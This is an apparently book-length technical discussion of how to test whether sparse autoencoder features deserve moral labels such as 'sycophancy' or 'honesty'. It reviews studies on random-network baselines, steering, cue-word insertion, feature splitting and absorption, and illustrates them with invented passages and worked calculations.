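| Passage | Activation | "Sycophancy" fits | "Lavish compliments in dialogue" fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "No general has ever equalled you, great Caesar," said the envoy. | 8 | Yes | Yes |
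| 2. "Your wisdom has no limit, master," said the steward. | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. "That was the finest speech I ever heard, sir," said the clerk, who wanted a promotion. | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. "Your Majesty sings more sweetly than any nightingale," said the courtier. | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The crowd cheered as workmen raised a statue of the emperor. | 2 | No | No |
| 6. The train to Leeds leaves at nine. | 0 | No | No |
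| 7. Stir in the flour and cook for two minutes. | 0 | No | No |
| 8. The court adjourned until Monday. | 0 | No | No |
| 9. Rainfall in March was below average. | 0 | No | No |
| 10. "Pass me the spanner," said the mechanic. | 0 | No | No |

Both labels predict every passage correctly except the statue, so each has a detection score of 0.90 on the ten passages. We can also calculate a simplified simulation score, with one prediction per passage instead of one per token. If the simulator predicts 1 wherever the label fits and 0 elsewhere, the correlation with the activations is 0.97 for each label. The two labels make identical predictions on these passages, so any score calculated from those predictions is the same for both. Adding another courtier or another weather report would not help distinguish the labels.

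Three further passages would:

- 11\. "You're right, it must be Tuesday," said the assistant, who knew it was Wednesday but never contradicted the director.
- 12\. The minister changed his forecast to the figure the president preferred.
- 13\. "You played more beautifully than anyone I have ever heard," the widow told the cellist, and she meant it.

Passages 11 and 12 describe sycophancy without a compliment, and passage 13 contains a lavish compliment without sycophancy. If the feature fires only on passage 13, "lavish compliments in dialogue" rises to 12 out of 13 (0.92) and "sycophancy" falls to 9 out of 13 (0.69). If it fires on 11 and 12 but not on 13, the two scores are reversed. If it fires on all three, neither label is adequate.

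A standard test draws its active passages from text on which the feature fires, so it might include something like passage 13. If the feature ignores passages like 11 and 12, the test is much less likely to include them, because they would have to turn up by chance among the silent passages. The test is therefore weakest at detecting a moral label that is too broad. A lenient judge could also hide the mismatch by counting the widow's praise as sycophancy, which would give the broader moral label credit for a narrower pattern.

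### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A high score may also reveal little about what the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks that had never learned a language. They first released the study in January 2025 and later revised it. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and compared five versions of each model:

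1. the trained model
2. the model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of a similar size
3. the same, except that the vectors assigned to tokens at the input and output stayed as trained
4. the model as it was before any training
5. a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector

For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and judged the labels by fuzzing. Heap and colleagues report the result as AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a random active example above a random silent one. Guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in small models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated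 a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The control helps explain how a random network can get good scores. A random network turns each token into a vector in a consistent way, so the word "small" produces a recognisable pattern wherever it occurs. A sparse autoencoder can find that pattern, and an explainer model can describe the word. When the same word gets a different vector each time, the pattern and the good scores disappear. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may make their input sparser, but they leave open how much this contributes.

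One feature came from a network whose parameters were all random. It fired on "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Andersen" and in a remark about Christian leaders. The explainer model's label mentioned nouns "often related to religion or technology". The network had learned nothing about religion, and the feature was detecting a token.

The comparison controls for patterns that come from the text and the network's design, without any learning. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that trained models contain nothing more. They propose measuring how abstract a feature is, using the spread of its activation over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top-activating examples, the entropy is

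H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that fires only on "honest" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high label scores, so using the two measures together shows a difference that the average score does not.

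This is a good answer to the claim that sparse autoencoders find only what is already in the text. It is less useful for judging whether a moral name fits a feature. A feature that fires on "wise", "glorious", "magnificent" and "peerless" has fairly high entropy, but it may still detect only words of praise. The control also had high entropy, though its labels explained almost nothing. Heap and colleagues say that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness.

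### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by keeping a trained language model and making parts of the sparse autoencoder random. One version fixed the feature directions dᵢ at random values, and another did the same with the encoder weights eᵢ. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, let each direction move during training, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

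The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with 73,728 features per dictionary. For each of 200 features, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 top-activating passages, and a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini applied the label to 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 where it was silent. The study compared the dictionaries on three other measures. Explained variance measures how well a dictionary reconstructs Gemma's activity. Probing measures how well a single feature predicts something about the text, such as its sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact in Gemma's output, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving related facts alone.

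| Measure | Fully trained | Best restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the restricted dictionaries had a feature labelled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The label may accurately describe the passages on which the feature fires. But the dictionary had random constraints, so neither the moral word nor a high score shows that training has found a natural unit of the model's processing.

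Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted dictionaries match the trained ones, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their results support. The label scores come from a single run. In statistical tests on the other measures, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Random encoder weights also lowered the label scores considerably, with only about 30 percent of those features scoring above 0.7.

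In the soft-frozen version, which scored 0.88, the encoder could still learn which passages should activate each feature, and this is what a label score tests. The feature directions also had some freedom to change. For example, a vector made of 0.8 times a random direction and 0.6 times a direction at right angles to it has length 1 and satisfies the restriction. That vector could have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept that the random direction did not represent at all. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, but they report only the other three measures for those.

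Their synthetic experiment is harder to dispute because they knew the right features. They generated vectors from 3,200 known directions and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were common. If real models behave similarly, good reconstruction is not evidence that a dictionary has features for rare concepts.

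Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They think a new type of dictionary that clearly beat the restricted versions would give stronger evidence of real learning.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the fish's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to show a pattern by chance.

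*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has similar problems, and cites the random-network study as one example. A search for moral features shows the risk. Bohacek and colleagues kept features whose average activation never fell across four increasing levels of sycophancy in the answers. Four different averages in random order would meet that rule one time in 24, so chance alone could produce about 2,700 candidates from a dictionary of 65,536 features before further filtering.

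The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on networks that lack the mechanism in question. Let T be the result for the real model, such as its average label score, and let B be the number of randomised networks. The p-value, which estimates how often a network without the mechanism would do at least as well, is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score T or higher) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's vectors. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model.

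A random baseline would not settle the dispute between "sycophancy" and "lavish compliments in dialogue", however, because both labels could easily beat it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a separate and deeper problem called non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More varied questions can rule out some of these explanations, as passages 11 to 13 do. Until someone asks them, a labeller should report every tied explanation, which for the first ten passages means recording both names.

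The same work warns against measuring one thing and making a claim about another, as when researchers read a concept from a network's vectors and conclude that the network computes the concept. Reporting a detection score as evidence that a model is inclined to flatter people would be a similar mistake. But the proposed rules do not apply to exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, and many feature labels are useful for such work.

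### Judging a feature without a label

A label can score low because the feature is incoherent or because the explainer model described a coherent feature badly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) separate these causes by testing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features without labels. In their main test, a person or a language model sees five passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth is an intruder that doesn't activate it. If the evaluator can regularly find the intruder, the other four must have something recognisable in common.

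Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and 78 percent on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. A faster method, which checks whether a small text-comparison model places activating passages close together, did little better than chance except on the strongest activations.

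In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but the activation in one fell in a different range of strength. When one activation was very weak and the other four were very strong, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. If these features simply switched on for one concept, strong and weak examples should have looked alike.

An advantage of this approach for moral features is that no moral word can influence the evaluator. But it doesn't settle what to call the feature. Given passages 1 to 4 and the train to Leeds, anyone would pick the train as the intruder, whether they thought the other passages were about sycophancy or compliments. A sincere compliment that didn't activate the feature would be a much more informative intruder, but Paulo and Belrose draw theirs from passages that activate other features, without looking for near misses.

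### Which claims a high score supports

A high score supports the wording claim, most strongly when the test includes weak activations and the label also beats a random baseline. It supports the concept claim only to the extent that the test includes passages where the moral matter appears without its usual wording, or the wording appears without the moral matter. Ordinary random sampling rarely provides enough of these passages.

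The behaviour claim needs different evidence, because simulation and detection measure only how well a label predicts when a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation when researchers activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the passages that activate it have no simple description. Over a larger set of features, they found a slight negative correlation between a label's fuzzing score and how well a separate description captured the feature's effect on the model's output. A label's success at predicting activations therefore doesn't show whether the feature changes what the model does. These scores give even less support to the motive claim, which concerns the model's reasons for an action, because the judge sees only passages of text.

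## Testing whether the feature responds to the moral matter or to its wording

Label scores rarely show whether an "honesty" feature responds to honest conduct or to the word "honest". Researchers can learn more by grading text from across the feature's full range of activation strengths, and even more by writing passages that contain either honest conduct or the vocabulary of honesty, but not both.

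### Specificity across the range of activation

Templeton and colleagues measured the specificity of four features in Claude 3 Sonnet: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, graded about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 to 3. The examples below show how the scale might apply to an "honesty" label.

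| Score | Relation between the label and the text | Invented example for "honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The concept is irrelevant throughout the passage | The feature fires on "platform" in a train timetable |
| 1 | The concept appears elsewhere in the passage, or the relation is vague | It fires on "Monday" in a court report that mentions perjury much earlier |
| 2 | The relation is loose, or the concept appears near the activating text | It fires on "buyer" just before the seller admits a fault |
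| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the activating text | It fires on "told him the truth" |

The strongest activations of all four features fitted their labels well, but the weaker the activation, the worse the fit. For example, the transport feature fired weakly on instructions about which holes to use when assembling machine parts.

A list of top examples doesn't show this decline. Suppose an honesty feature fires on 1,000 tokens. The strongest 100 score 3, the next 300 score 2, and the weakest 600 score 0 or 1. The top 20 examples all come from the strongest 100, so the label looks perfect, but it cleanly fits only 10 percent of the tokens the feature fires on.

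Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for why weak activations fit a feature's label poorly. The model may use the strength of a feature to represent its confidence that a concept is present. The feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, so that an honesty feature would respond a little to frankness or accuracy. The label may be slightly wrong, with the error showing only on weaker examples. The sparse autoencoder may also have separated the features imperfectly, or features whose directions are not quite perpendicular may interfere with one another.

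Interference can make an honesty feature fire on a passage that contains no honesty. Suppose the honesty feature's encoder weights have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction of a courtroom feature, also of length 1. A passage that activates the courtroom feature at 8 adds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to the honesty feature's input. If the honesty feature's bias is −1 and nothing else contributes, it fires at 0.6.

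If interference from the courtroom feature causes the weak activations, they should disappear when the same events are set in a kitchen. If they reflect confidence, they should strengthen as the passage makes the honesty less ambiguous. If the label is wrong, some other label should fit both the weak and the strong examples.

Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about the weakest activations. They found that rounding small values to zero can improve specificity with little loss in reconstruction, and they note that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. This is a good reason to concentrate on strong activations when studying what drives the output, but a weaker one when choosing a moral name. Honest conduct that nobody calls honest may activate the feature only weakly, and discarding those cases would remove the evidence needed to tell whether the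 feature responds to honesty or to the word "honest".

The four features also had unusually simple labels, which the group chose to make automatic grading more reliable. A grader can easily tell whether a passage mentions a bridge. If the label were "honesty", the grader might give a 3 to "to be honest, the soup was cold", and a feature that detects only the word could then get a perfect specificity curve. The rubric also applies only to text on which the feature fires, so it does not measure how often the feature misses the concept. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring those misses, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias.

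They used a more demanding check on features for computer code. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also fired on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. Another feature fired on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" to add numbers, but not when it defined "bar" to multiply them. A test of a moral label likewise needs to change the meaning while keeping the wording the same.

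### Coffee, coffins and cameras

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results of the Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 32 public dictionaries, one per layer, each with 32,768 features. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels. In their notation, 18/9463 means feature 9463 in layer 18.

That feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved much as its label suggests. It fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in a paragraph about a café, and on German and Japanese translations of the paragraph, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". The researchers then used the 0 to 3 scale in reverse, writing a few sentences to fit each score and measuring how strongly the feature fired on them. Both the highest and the average activation rose with each increase in score. Because this test starts from the text, it also gives some evidence about relevant text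 on which the feature fails to fire, although a few sentences per score is a small sample.

The steering results were also consistent with the label. The steering coefficient sets how far the researchers push a feature up or down, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. At a coefficient of 2, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. At −2, its sentence about Swedish breakfasts no longer mentioned coffee.

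Other features with equally plausible labels did much worse.

| Feature | Label | Where else it fires | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29/30028 | "references to coffee" | "coffin" | At −20, a sentence about a funeral no longer mentions a coffin, but related words such as "casket" appear |
| 18/14711 | "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Camera exposure | At −10, a passage about photography avoids the word "exposure" |
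| 18/6893 | "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | "morsel" and "morals" | Other words containing "mor" are affected as well as "Morocco" |

In the funeral example, the steered model could still write about a coffin under another name, so the feature apparently controls the letters "coff", not an idea. If the researchers had used only prompts about drinks, suppressing those letters would have removed coffee from the output and seemed to confirm the label. Steering can therefore seem to confirm a wrong label when the prompts don't test the idea separately from its spelling. Similarly, someone who tested the "Morocco" feature only on essays about ethics might have called it "morality".

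Ronge and colleagues also found features that depend heavily on neighbouring words. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" alone but fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. Another fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which fits its label about coffee and its origins. Testing a feature on isolated words would miss both patterns.

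Some features were active almost everywhere. One labelled "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings" fired on about 94 percent of tokens. Ordinary text is about accountability much less often than that, so the feature must often fire on text the label doesn't describe, however convincing the top examples look.

When features had similar labels, the labels were also a poor guide to what each feature responds to. For five coffee features in layer 18, the researchers compiled ten terms to suit each label and compared the features' activations. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five sets of terms.

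The feature closest to a moral one was 17/16706, "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". It fired strongly on "regret", "grief", "sorrow" and "sadness", and at a coefficient of 10 it made Llama turn "The best thing that ever happened to me was" into a sad story. Ronge and colleagues count this as a success, and the label fits. But the strongest activations fell on words that name an emotion, so the feature may not respond to sorrow that a passage only implies. It covers grief over a death as well as regret over a wrong, so "guilt" or "remorse" would be too narrow a name.

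Steering was often erratic. Increasing a tennis feature by a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6. At every strength tried, a feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

Ronge and colleagues present these as selected examples and do not estimate how common such failures are. The 32 dictionaries hold more than a million features, so a dozen bad labels are too few to tell whether such failures are typical or rare. The researchers argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people rely on features for safety. That seems right for safety-critical uses, but it does not mean that most labels are wrong.

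### Inserting cue words and rewriting the passage

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested a large group of features systematically. Earlier researchers had found features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text and had called them reasoning features. But written reasoning is full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", and a feature for those words would pass the same test. To count as a genuine reasoning feature under the new study's definition, a feature has to meet three conditions:

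1. It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
3. It remains stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Imagine that the model's vector for a piece of reasoning is

h = a v₁ + b g

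Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears every time, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The term b g represents what varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over m other perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder with penalty λ does best by shrinking the activation along each direction by λ/2 and setting any activation smaller than λ/2 to zero.

With a = 1, b = 1, m = 100 and λ = 0.5, the cue and the varying part are equally strong on average, but the varying part has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction. The cue keeps an activation of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Most of the other activations fall below 0.25 and become zero, and by the study's formula, less than 1.5 percent of the varying part's squared length remains on average. Honesty could plausibly have the same structure, since people use a few stable words for it but act honestly in many different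 ways. However, the model is highly simplified, and Ma and colleagues offer it as a motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how sparse autoencoders learn.

The experiments began with 1,000 samples of reasoning and 1,000 samples of general web text, cut to 64 tokens each. For each feature, the researchers took the highest activation in every sample and calculated

d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / s

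where s is the standard deviation of the activations within the two groups. In most configurations of model, layer and reasoning collection, they kept the 100 features with the largest d. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text and calculated d again, this time comparing the altered text with the original.

In the main experiments, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates fired significantly more after the insertion, and in additional models the share was as low as 43 percent. These figures include effects as small as d = 0.2. Large effects (d of at least 0.8) occurred for 23 to 66 percent of candidates in the main experiments but only 1 to 8 percent in two older Gemma models. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its strongest effect, which made them more likely to find sensitivity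 to wording.

The remaining features went through a rewriting test. Gemini 3 Pro received examples of a feature's activations, proposed an explanation and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning, which counted against the feature if it activated the feature at more than half its highest value on the reasoning samples. The second was a rewrite that preserved the reasoning, which counted against the feature if the activation fell below 5 percent of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, then judged whether the feature was genuine. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

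None of the 248 features in the main rewriting test met the definition, and neither did any of 117 features in three further models. This is strong evidence against naming a feature "reasoning" because it fires more on reasoning text, but weaker evidence that no reasoning feature exists. A determined search for exceptions might disqualify many useful features, and the main experiments did not include a feature already known to track its concept, which would have shown whether any feature could pass. Gemini also based its judgments partly on counterexamples it had written itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond to both cues and reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many features.

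### Features for longer stretches of text

The poor results may partly come from building features out of single tokens. A reader usually cannot tell from one token that somebody has changed a plan or disclosed an awkward fact. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead. Their simplest version, Mean-Chunk, averages the model's vectors over a chunk and learns to reconstruct the average. Another, Cross-Chunk, learns to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk, which may favour information the two chunks share despite different wording.

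The researchers compared these with two token-level dictionaries, BatchTopK and Temporal, on the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In each dictionary, they looked for one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. Backtracking doesn't require the word "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and the word also has other uses, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

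DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model, wrote 500 passages for each kind of reasoning. The researchers used 400 of each kind to choose the features and held back 100 for the test. They set each feature's threshold so that no more than 5 percent of a set of ordinary documents exceeded it. DeepSeek then rewrote every held-back passage in two ways. The cue-free version kept the reasoning but removed the familiar words, and the cue-only version kept some of those words but removed the reasoning.

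Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66 percent of the cue-free passages, while the features from the two token-level dictionaries each detected under 5 percent. This shows that a sparse autoencoder feature can detect at least one abstract relation in unfamiliar wording.

Wang and colleagues combine the two tests by averaging the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. Across the five kinds of reasoning, BatchTopK scored 46.6 percent and Temporal 25.9 percent. Three versions of a dictionary that combines the Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk methods scored 59.2 to 64.0 percent. A feature that never fired would score 50 percent, because it would miss every cue-free passage and reject every cue-only one. The combined dictionaries did better than the token-level ones, but by less than one might expect from the backtracking result alone.

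The test's design also made it harder for the token-level dictionaries. The researchers took trigger words from those dictionaries' own features, removed them from the cue-free passages and kept them in the cue-only ones. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people searching for reasoning in practice will often want passages without obvious cues. Temporal did best on the original passages, which contained the cues. The scoring method also affected the results. When the researchers pooled BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the threshold, its detection of the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points and its rejection of cue-only passages rose by 24.

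### A two-by-two test for "honesty"

The same design can test a moral label. None of the four groups in this section ran it on a moral feature, so the passages and counts below are invented. The test needs passages that show honest conduct described in moral words, honest conduct described without them, and moral words without honest conduct.

| | With moral words | Without moral words |
|---|---|---|
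| **Honest conduct** | Ada was honest with the buyer and told him that the engine was cracked. | Ada pointed out the crack before the buyer had opened the bonnet. |
| **No honest conduct** | "Honestly, it's a perfect engine," said Ada, who had painted over the crack. | Ada painted over the crack before the buyer arrived. |

All four passages involve the same seller, buyer and car, so a feature for car sales would fire on all of them. A real test would use many such sets with different people, places and kinds of honesty. Someone should write the passages before seeing how the feature responds, and two people should agree on which show honest conduct.

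The moral words should include the feature's own most activating words as well as obvious ones like "honest" and "truthful". Otherwise a feature that responds to the word "frankly" could be mistaken for one that responds to honesty. The passages without moral words also need varied phrasing, because if they all use "pointed out", a feature that responds to that phrase would be mistaken for an honesty feature too.

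Suppose there are 40 passages of each kind, and a feature counts as firing when it exceeds a threshold that few ordinary passages reach. Four features, all labelled "honesty", might give these results:

| Feature | Conduct and words | Conduct only | Words only | Neither | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 38 | 3 | 36 | 1 | Honesty vocabulary |
| Q | 37 | 31 | 6 | 2 | Honest conduct in most wordings |
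| R | 39 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Honest conduct that the text also calls honest |
| S | 38 | 30 | 33 | 2 | Either the conduct or the vocabulary |

All four features fire on nearly every passage that has both the conduct and the words, so their top-activating examples could look alike.

We can measure the effect of conduct by subtracting the firing rate without honest conduct from the rate with it, and do the same for words. For feature P, the effect of conduct is (38 + 3 − 36 − 1) / 80 = 0.05, and the effect of words is (38 + 36 − 3 − 1) / 80 = 0.88. For feature Q, the effect is 0.75 for conduct and 0.13 for words, so only Q gives good support for the concept claim.

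These two numbers barely distinguish R from S. The effects of conduct and words are 0.46 and 0.49 for R, and 0.41 and 0.49 for S, although R needs both together and S needs only one. A report should therefore include all four counts. S may combine two separate patterns, or it may respond to honesty as a topic, and its label should mention both possibilities until tests on more passages show which is right.

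The passages without honest conduct should include both neutral and deceitful ones. "Ada washed the car before the buyer arrived" is neutral, whereas painting over a crack to hide it from the buyer is deceitful. If a feature fires on honest disclosure and on the hidden crack but not on the washed car, it probably responds to honesty and deceit alike. "Honesty" would then be a misleading name for it, even though the feature responds to the conduct and not to the wording.

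Forty passages of each kind leave considerable uncertainty. Feature Q fired on 31 of 40, or 78 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 62 to 88 percent. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish Q from P, but not to rank Q against a feature that fired on 28.

A low count for conduct without moral words can also have several causes. The feature may detect vocabulary, as P seems to, a narrower feature may activate on those cases instead, or the language model may have failed to detect the honesty in the passage. The labeller can test the last possibility by asking the model whether Ada dealt fairly with the buyer. If it answers correctly on the passages where the feature is inactive, the model has the information in some form, and the labeller should look for it in the rest of the dictionary.

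## Checking how the dictionary has divided the moral concept

The phrase "the honesty feature" implies that a dictionary has only one. A small dictionary might have one feature that fires on many kinds of honest conduct, while a larger one for the same language model might have separate features for candour, confession, factual accuracy and the word "honest". Testing one feature can't show how the dictionary has divided the concept, so the labeller also has to look at nearby features and at other dictionaries.

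### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues described it in 2023 using base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. They trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same small model. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The middle one had three base64 features, and the largest had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the group decoded the strings and found that it responded to strings that encoded ordinary text.

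Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary split into two features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-feature dictionary. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so a larger dictionary can add concepts as well as divide them.

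The narrower features can differ in their effects too. In the small model, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A narrower feature for "the" in writing about machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues also found that features from one dictionary could both split and merge in the next, so a larger dictionary does not simply subdivide each feature of a smaller one.

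Suppose a large dictionary has split honesty into four features, and a test collection contains 1,000 tokens that express honesty in some form. The candour feature fires on 350 of them, factual accuracy on 300, confession on 250 and the word "honest" on 100, with no overlap. If someone finds the candour feature first and labels it "honesty", all its top-activating examples may fit the label, but the feature misses 65 percent of the tokens, so "candour" would be a better name. Changing honesty in general would require steering several features together.

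"The honesty feature" could therefore mean the broad feature in a small dictionary, the whole group in a large one, or whichever member of the group a search returned. If a report gives the dictionary's size and the feature's number, readers can at least tell which one is meant.

A model may have a general concept of honesty even if a large dictionary has no general honesty feature. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, explain this with punctuation. If a dictionary has features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, what those marks have in common is still part of each feature's direction. The language model may use that common part even though the dictionary has no separate feature for it.

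### Feature absorption

A split is fairly easy to spot when the general feature has disappeared. Feature absorption is harder to spot because the general feature still looks intact, but it no longer fires on some cases that a narrower feature now represents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) by studying spelling, where the right answer is known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and examined how public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features represented the first letter of each word.

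For comparison, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter. Each probe's weights form a direction that researchers can compare with the features' directions. No dictionary had first-letter features as accurate as the probes.

Feature 6510 in one layer 3 dictionary showed why. It fired on most words beginning with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. The F1 score combines precision (how often a word begins with S when the feature fires) with sensitivity (how often the feature fires when a word begins with S), and a perfect classifier scores 1. But feature 6510 did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085 fired instead. Its strongest activations were on "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, so a labeller would reasonably call it a feature for the word "short".

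Feature 1085 also carried information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 usually did, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the part of feature 1085's direction that lay along the probe, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

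To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which every first-letter feature for that letter was silent. A word counted as a case of absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = number of absorbed words / number of words the probe classifies correctly

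They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features per token. Bussmann and colleagues later used the same spelling task on dictionaries of 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B. A standard design with an average of 40 active features per token had an absorption rate of 0.49.

Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several features jointly absorb the general one or where the general feature still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later position in the prompt.

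### Why training favours absorption

Absorption lowers the sparse autoencoder's training loss. Let g and s be unit vectors at right angles, where g represents dishonesty in general and s represents whatever distinguishes flattery from other kinds of dishonesty. Suppose all flattery is insincere, so s never occurs without g. A passage about a forged receipt produces g, and a piece of flattery produces g + s.

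One possible dictionary has a feature for each direction. Another has the same dishonesty feature, but its second feature points in the merged direction (g + s)/√2, which also has length 1.

| Dictionary | Activations on the forged receipt | Penalty | Activations on the flattery | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: g and s | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Merged: g and (g + s)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

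Both dictionaries reconstruct both passages perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty (the table leaves out the factor λ). If 40 percent of the dishonest passages are flattery, the average penalty is 1.40 for the separate features (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) and 1.17 for the merged ones (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.41). Training therefore favours the merged version, in which the dishonesty feature does not activate on flattery.

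The encoder can easily keep the dishonesty feature from activating on the flattery. With encoder weights g − s and no bias, the feature's activation is (g − s) · g = 1 on the receipt and (g − s) · (g + s) = 1 − 1 = 0 on the flattery.

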